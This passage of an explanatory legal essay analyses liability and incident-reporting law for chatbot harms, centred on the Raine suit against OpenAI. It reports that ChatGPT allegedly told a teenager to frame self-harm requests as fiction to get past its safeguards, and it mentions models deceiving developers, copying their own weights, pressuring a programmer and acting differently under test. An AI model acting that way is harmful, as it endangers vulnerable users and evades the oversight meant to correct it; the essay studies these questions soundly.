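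Adam's parents, the Raines, had already argued that ChatGPT taught him how to get round its safeguards. According to their complaint, it told him that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. They say it later resisted a request but answered when he gave a creative reason. After OpenAI's filing, their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

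If that account is accurate, the exchange was a jailbreak, because Adam got text that the safeguards were meant to block by saying it was for fiction. But he hardly outwitted the product, since he needed no technical skill and the product had suggested the excuse. Under the test from the Copilot cases, the company also could not fairly blame him.

The 100 referrals are also weaker evidence than they seem. The Raines describe a pattern in which ChatGPT offered a crisis line and then carried on with the subject. They also say OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and never ended a conversation. If both claims are true, OpenAI had a system that could detect danger but did little about it.

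Outsiders can't settle the dispute from quotations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. A judge or jury would need the full record, as with Colin Fraser's question to Copilot.

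OpenAI's defence uses the security frame and puts the user at fault. The Raines say the death was "not a glitch" and that ChatGPT was working as designed. They blame a trained habit of agreeing with whatever a user expresses, which is a claim about a disposition. They sometimes describe ChatGPT as having aims, for instance when they say in their complaint that it "actively worked to displace" Adam's relatives and friends. But their legal claims don't require it to have aims. To win on defective design, the parents have to prove facts about the product and its effects.

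More than a year later, the case is part of a much larger group. The Superior Court of California (2026) ordered its coordination with other suits in February, although the Raines opposed this. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in that order. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that there were about two dozen by July and that lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Swift thought the litigation could take years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side in August. The families' suits were still pending when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San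 Francisco* appeared on 1 December 2026.

### Foreseeable misuse

Standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb is misuse, but any chair maker could predict it, so a court may still find the chair defective if it collapses. Product liability law calls this foreseeable misuse. A warning or a rule in the terms of service doesn't make a misuse unforeseeable, and a rule against it suggests that the company had thought of it.

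California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines rely on both. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the other, it is defective if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The state's standard jury instructions limit the misuse defence to misuse so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Juries can also reduce an award if the injured person was partly to blame.

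Jailbreaks in general are easy to foresee. Users have been posting them for years, and OpenAI has offered money for one. Claiming that a request was for fiction was already one of the oldest tricks when Adam Raine used ChatGPT. A jailbreak would be harder to call foreseeable if it depended on a string of gibberish that took days of computing to find, or if it worked once in thousands of attempts.

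But a maker is not liable for every misuse it can foresee. Knife makers know that some people will use knives as weapons, but courts don't treat a sharp kitchen knife as defective for that reason. The plaintiff usually has to show that a safer design was practical. The Raines point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material outright, while under OpenAI's guidelines it only had to "take extra care" with suicide. They also say the company could end harmful conversations automatically. OpenAI can reply that a chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide would cut off people who need to talk and would refuse novelists and nurses.

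The complaint also cites OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-4o reportedly scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single prompt, but 73.5% in longer conversations. The tests may have used different questions, so conversation length might not explain the whole gap. The scores are still relevant to whether the harm was foreseeable, because Adam had long conversations and OpenAI knew that many customers did.

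A less obvious question is whether ChatGPT counts as a product, since American product liability law developed around physical goods. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, describes the suits as applying "familiar tort doctrines" (rules on civil wrongs for which a court can award damages) to a new situation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that in an earlier case over a teenager's death, a judge let most claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed and rejected its free-speech defence at that stage.

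Victims who never used the chatbot have a simpler answer to the misuse defence, because they broke no rules. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes one such case, in which the plaintiffs say ChatGPT contributed to a man killing his mother and then himself. OpenAI can still argue that the son's act, not its product, caused her death.

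### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has already settled some of these points. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. An explanatory recital extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children.

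Article 13 is the most relevant to jailbreaks. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company's liability to the victim stays the same. The recitals give the example of an outsider who exploits a product's cybersecurity weakness. However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault.

Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and uses its answer to injure a neighbour. If a court finds the safeguards defective under the directive, the company can't reduce what it owes the neighbour by blaming the user, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the user. If the user is injured instead, the company can cite the user's own conduct in its defence. The court therefore doesn't have to choose between the company and the user, the two culprits in a security story.

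Under the directive, a company normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect comes from its own software updates or from failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. Leaving a known jailbreak unpatched could therefore count against a company. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and if a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. That would help with disputes like the one over Copilot.

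Several of the cases would still fail. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so nobody could recover damages merely because Sydney insulted them or Grok praised Hitler. Under the recitals, information such as the contents of an e-book is also not a product. A company could argue that a dangerous answer is information, like a recipe in a book. A claimant would reply that the software is the defective product because it chose and composed the answer for one reader. European courts have not yet decided which argument is right for chatbots.

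### What counts as an incident

Liability law deals with harm after it happens. Newer AI laws also require developers to plan for risks and report incidents, and their definitions come closer than liability law does to distinguishing misuse from a model's own conduct.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to developers of the largest models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the law's main duties, including publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical safety incidents. A California Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

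The act's "catastrophic risks" are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises the three routes to such harm as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous crime, and loss of control. Only the weapons route clearly describes misuse, since somebody has to want the help. For autonomous crime, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight" and either carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Murder depends partly on the killer's intent, so a court would have to decide whether to imagine a human's intent behind the model's conduct or leave intent out.

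The act excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This is a legal version of the question about uplift. It is also stricter than Anthropic's argument about Fable 5, because a developer can't rely on rival models giving the same answer.

Companies must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

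1. Access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights without permission, resulting in death or injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. "Loss of control" of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The deception category is the closest any of these laws comes to the hidden-mind frame. It requires no injury and concerns the model's conduct towards its developer. But it doesn't cover the model's motives, and it excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

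New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and "unauthorized use" of a model as separate kinds of incident. This was the clearest line between the two frames in any of the laws, although either event counted only if it showed an increased risk of very serious harm. The amended act largely adopts California's definitions instead, but keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

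The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results. The term covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, whether or not a user tricked the system. The act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which makers of high-risk systems must consider when they assess risks.

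The act's voluntary code of practice separates the two more fully. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also asks companies to consider a model's "propensities", such as misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness". European regulators can therefore consider evidence about how a model tends to behave without relying on any theory of its mind. For reporting deadlines, the code puts the theft of a model's weights in the same category as a model copying out its own weights, which makes sense in an emergency, when nobody may yet know which has happened.

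The table sorts the cases as if these rules had applied at the time and had covered the models involved.

| Case | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, Sydney, the grandma exploit and SupremacyAGI | No incident | No incident, without evidence of serious harm |
| Grok's antisemitic posts and undressed images | No incident | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental-rights laws |
| The fine-tuned GPT-4o | No incident; the answers came from an experiment | No incident, but evidence about propensities |
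| NBC's weapons test | A risk to plan for, but no incident | A systemic risk, but no incident |
| The Fable 5 bypass | No incident on the public evidence | No incident on the public evidence |
| Adam Raine's death | Doubtful; it depends on what "loss of control" means | Probably, if it had happened in the EU and ChatGPT contributed |
| The agents of summer 2026 | Only if they deceived their own developer | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

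California's definitions leave out nearly everything in the table. The Raine case involved a death, but a chatbot that answers its user's questions is not out of control in the ordinary sense. The act does not define the phrase. The agent that pressured a programmer deceived an outsider, while the act covers deception of the developer. Legislators set out to cover catastrophes, so these gaps may not be mistakes, but they mean the reporting laws will produce few public records of the jailbreaks and odd behaviour that journalists write about.

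### Patching, disclosure and protection for testers

If a jailbreak is a security flaw, the natural response is to fix it, tell the people affected and encourage outsiders to look for others. The company can begin within hours, without needing a theory of what the model is, and can check whether the particular prompt still works.

Patches have limits, as the earlier cases showed. A small change in wording can make a patched jailbreak work again, and a stricter classifier blocks more innocent requests. More seriously, a company can fix every known bypass and still have a badly trained model. Betley's insecure-code model, for example, might have passed a test of refusals, and GPT-4o's perfect single-prompt score on self-harm could have been similarly misleading.

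Disclosure also carries risks. A detailed notice can help people repeat an attack before a fix exists, which is why NBC withheld its prompt. A company that keeps careful records of jailbreaks may also worry that future plaintiffs will use them to show that harm was foreseeable. Mandatory reporting solves part of this problem because companies can no longer protect themselves by choosing not to report.

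Blaming users instead leads to remedies such as monitoring conversations, closing accounts and calling the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints by people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Other families had already sued OpenAI for not alerting the police to the alleged shooter. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the Florida State University gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts create such a duty, companies will read more private conversations and mistakenly report some harmless users, such as novelists and worried teenagers.

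People who look for jailbreaks have weak legal protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing the tester's account. OpenAI's rule against bypassing safeguards, which it cited against Adam Raine, has no obvious exception for a reporter testing a jailbreak.

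In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. That October the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the law against breaking digital locks. It found that the obstacles to the research came mainly from companies' control over access to their services. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside testers. Signatories to the EU's code do promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators of the models it covers, provided the evaluators follow conditions such as avoiding disruption, respecting users' data and using the company's disclosure procedure.

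The choice of frame can affect who gets this protection. The Justice Department's policy is about finding a "security flaw or vulnerability". That description fits somebody who gets past a weapons filter more clearly than somebody who asks a model a thousand ordinary questions to see whether it favours one race or becomes hostile when criticised. Yet the second person may have better evidence about the model's disposition. A good safe harbour would cover both, with firm conditions, because people who want a weapon recipe can call themselves researchers.

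### Testing and changing the model

If the problem is a disposition, a company has to measure it, restrict the model where that disposition matters and change the training. Regulators could require repeated tests and published results. If a model tends to deceive people, they could deny it access to email or the open internet but still let it summarise documents. In the Raine case, this approach would mean examining how often GPT-4o encouraged distressed users across many conversations, then training it to do so less. OpenAI's parental controls, announced after the suit, may help families notice trouble but don't alter that tendency.

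These remedies are slower and rest on less settled science. Nobody has agreed how often a model must misbehave before it is unfit for release. A 1% rate could be trivial for bad jokes but intolerable for encouraging suicide. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and a pass applies only to the version tested.

Limits on deployment have the most immediate effect, so they need the strongest evidence. The order that took Fable 5 offline showed that a government can quickly withdraw a model before publishing the tests that would justify doing so. Changes to training can also have side effects. For example, a model trained to avoid every sad or angry subject would be useless to somebody in distress.

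Critics such as Molloy also object that talk of minds distracts officials from ordinary enforcement. An agency can ask whether a company misled parents about safety without waiting for researchers to agree on whether a chatbot has feelings or what it wants, which could take a very long time.

The record from 2026 suggests that officials aren't waiting. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced in October, with many claims resembling those that states had recently settled with Meta. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman that month, alleging that the company broke consumer protection law with a chatbot that gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). These suits came within weeks of a wave of headlines about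 rogue models. The nonprofits that sued in November mentioned the rogue models in the first paragraph of their complaint but relied on California's general law against unfair business practices.
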